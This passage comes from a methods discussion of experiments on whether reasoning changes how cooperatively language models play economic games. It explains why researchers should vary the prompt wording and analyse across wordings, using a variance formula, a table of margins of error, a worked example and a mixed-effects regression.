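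The study did not turn reasoning on and off, so it cannot show whether reasoning causes this habit. General capability and performance were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.16), but with eight models the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to +0.8. Running the automated conditions with reasoning on and off would show whether reasoning changes a model's willingness to share, its competence, or both.

### Sampling across prompts

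Most margins of error in this literature measure how much a model's answers vary when researchers repeat the same prompt. Li and Shirado's 100 trials give a precise estimate of the gap between GPT-4o and o1 for their wording of the public goods game. Repeating that wording 10,000 times would shrink the margin but would not show how a different wording would affect the gap.

The text around a game can have a large effect on the outcome. Madmoun and Lahlou had agents play a series of games and added lessons from each game to the next prompt. The agents earned an average of 153.6 tokens in the last game when another model wrote strategic lessons, and 251.1 in the same game when the prompts gave generic advice such as "Consider your options carefully".

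To measure this kind of variation, an experimenter can write many versions of the same game and run each with reasoning on and off. Let W be the number of wordings and n the number of trials per wording in each condition. The variance of the estimated average effect is then approximately

τ²/W + 2v/(Wn),

where τ is the standard deviation of the true effect across wordings and v is the variance of a single decision. More trials of one wording shrink only the second term. The first shrinks only with more wordings.

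Suppose that τ is 20 points and that the model cooperates about half the time, so that v is 0.25. With 100 trials per condition, the 95% margins for the average effect across wordings would be:

| Wordings | Trials per wording in each condition | Margin if all trials are treated as independent | Actual margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | ±14 points | ±42 points |
| 20 | 5 | ±14 points | ±16 points |
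| 100 | 1 | ±14 points | ±14 points |

Using twenty wordings takes no more runs than using one and gives a much more accurate average. Researchers cannot calculate the actual margin of error from a study with one wording, because it provides no information about τ.

The simplest analysis computes the effect separately for each wording and treats those effects as the data. For example, eight wordings, each with 100 trials per condition, might give effects of −60, −45, −10, −30, +5, −40, −20 and 0 points. The mean is −25 and the standard deviation is 22.8. The standard error is 22.8/√8, or 8.1, which gives a 95% interval from −44 to −6. Pooling the 800 trials in each condition as though they were independent would give a margin of error of about 5 points, roughly a quarter of the correct one. An experimenter who had used only the first wording would have reported an effect of −60 points.

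A mixed-effects logistic regression does the same job while taking floors and ceilings into account:

log-odds of cooperation = β₀ + β₁R + u + vR.

R is 1 with reasoning and 0 without it. Each wording has its own u, which is how cooperative it makes the model in general, and its own v, which is how far it shifts the effect of reasoning. β₁ estimates the average effect, and the spread of v shows how much the effect depends on the wording. Wordings under which the model always cooperates or always defects add little information about the size of the effect.

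Choosing what to vary takes some judgment. Option labels, their order and the phrasing of the rules should not matter to the research question, so it makes sense to randomise them and average the results, as Affonso did for labels and order. The stated goal, the number of rounds and the visible history change the problem the player faces. Averaging over these would combine situations in which reasoning may have opposite effects, as it did for Gemma, so the experimenter should set them deliberately and report the effect of reasoning separately for each setting.
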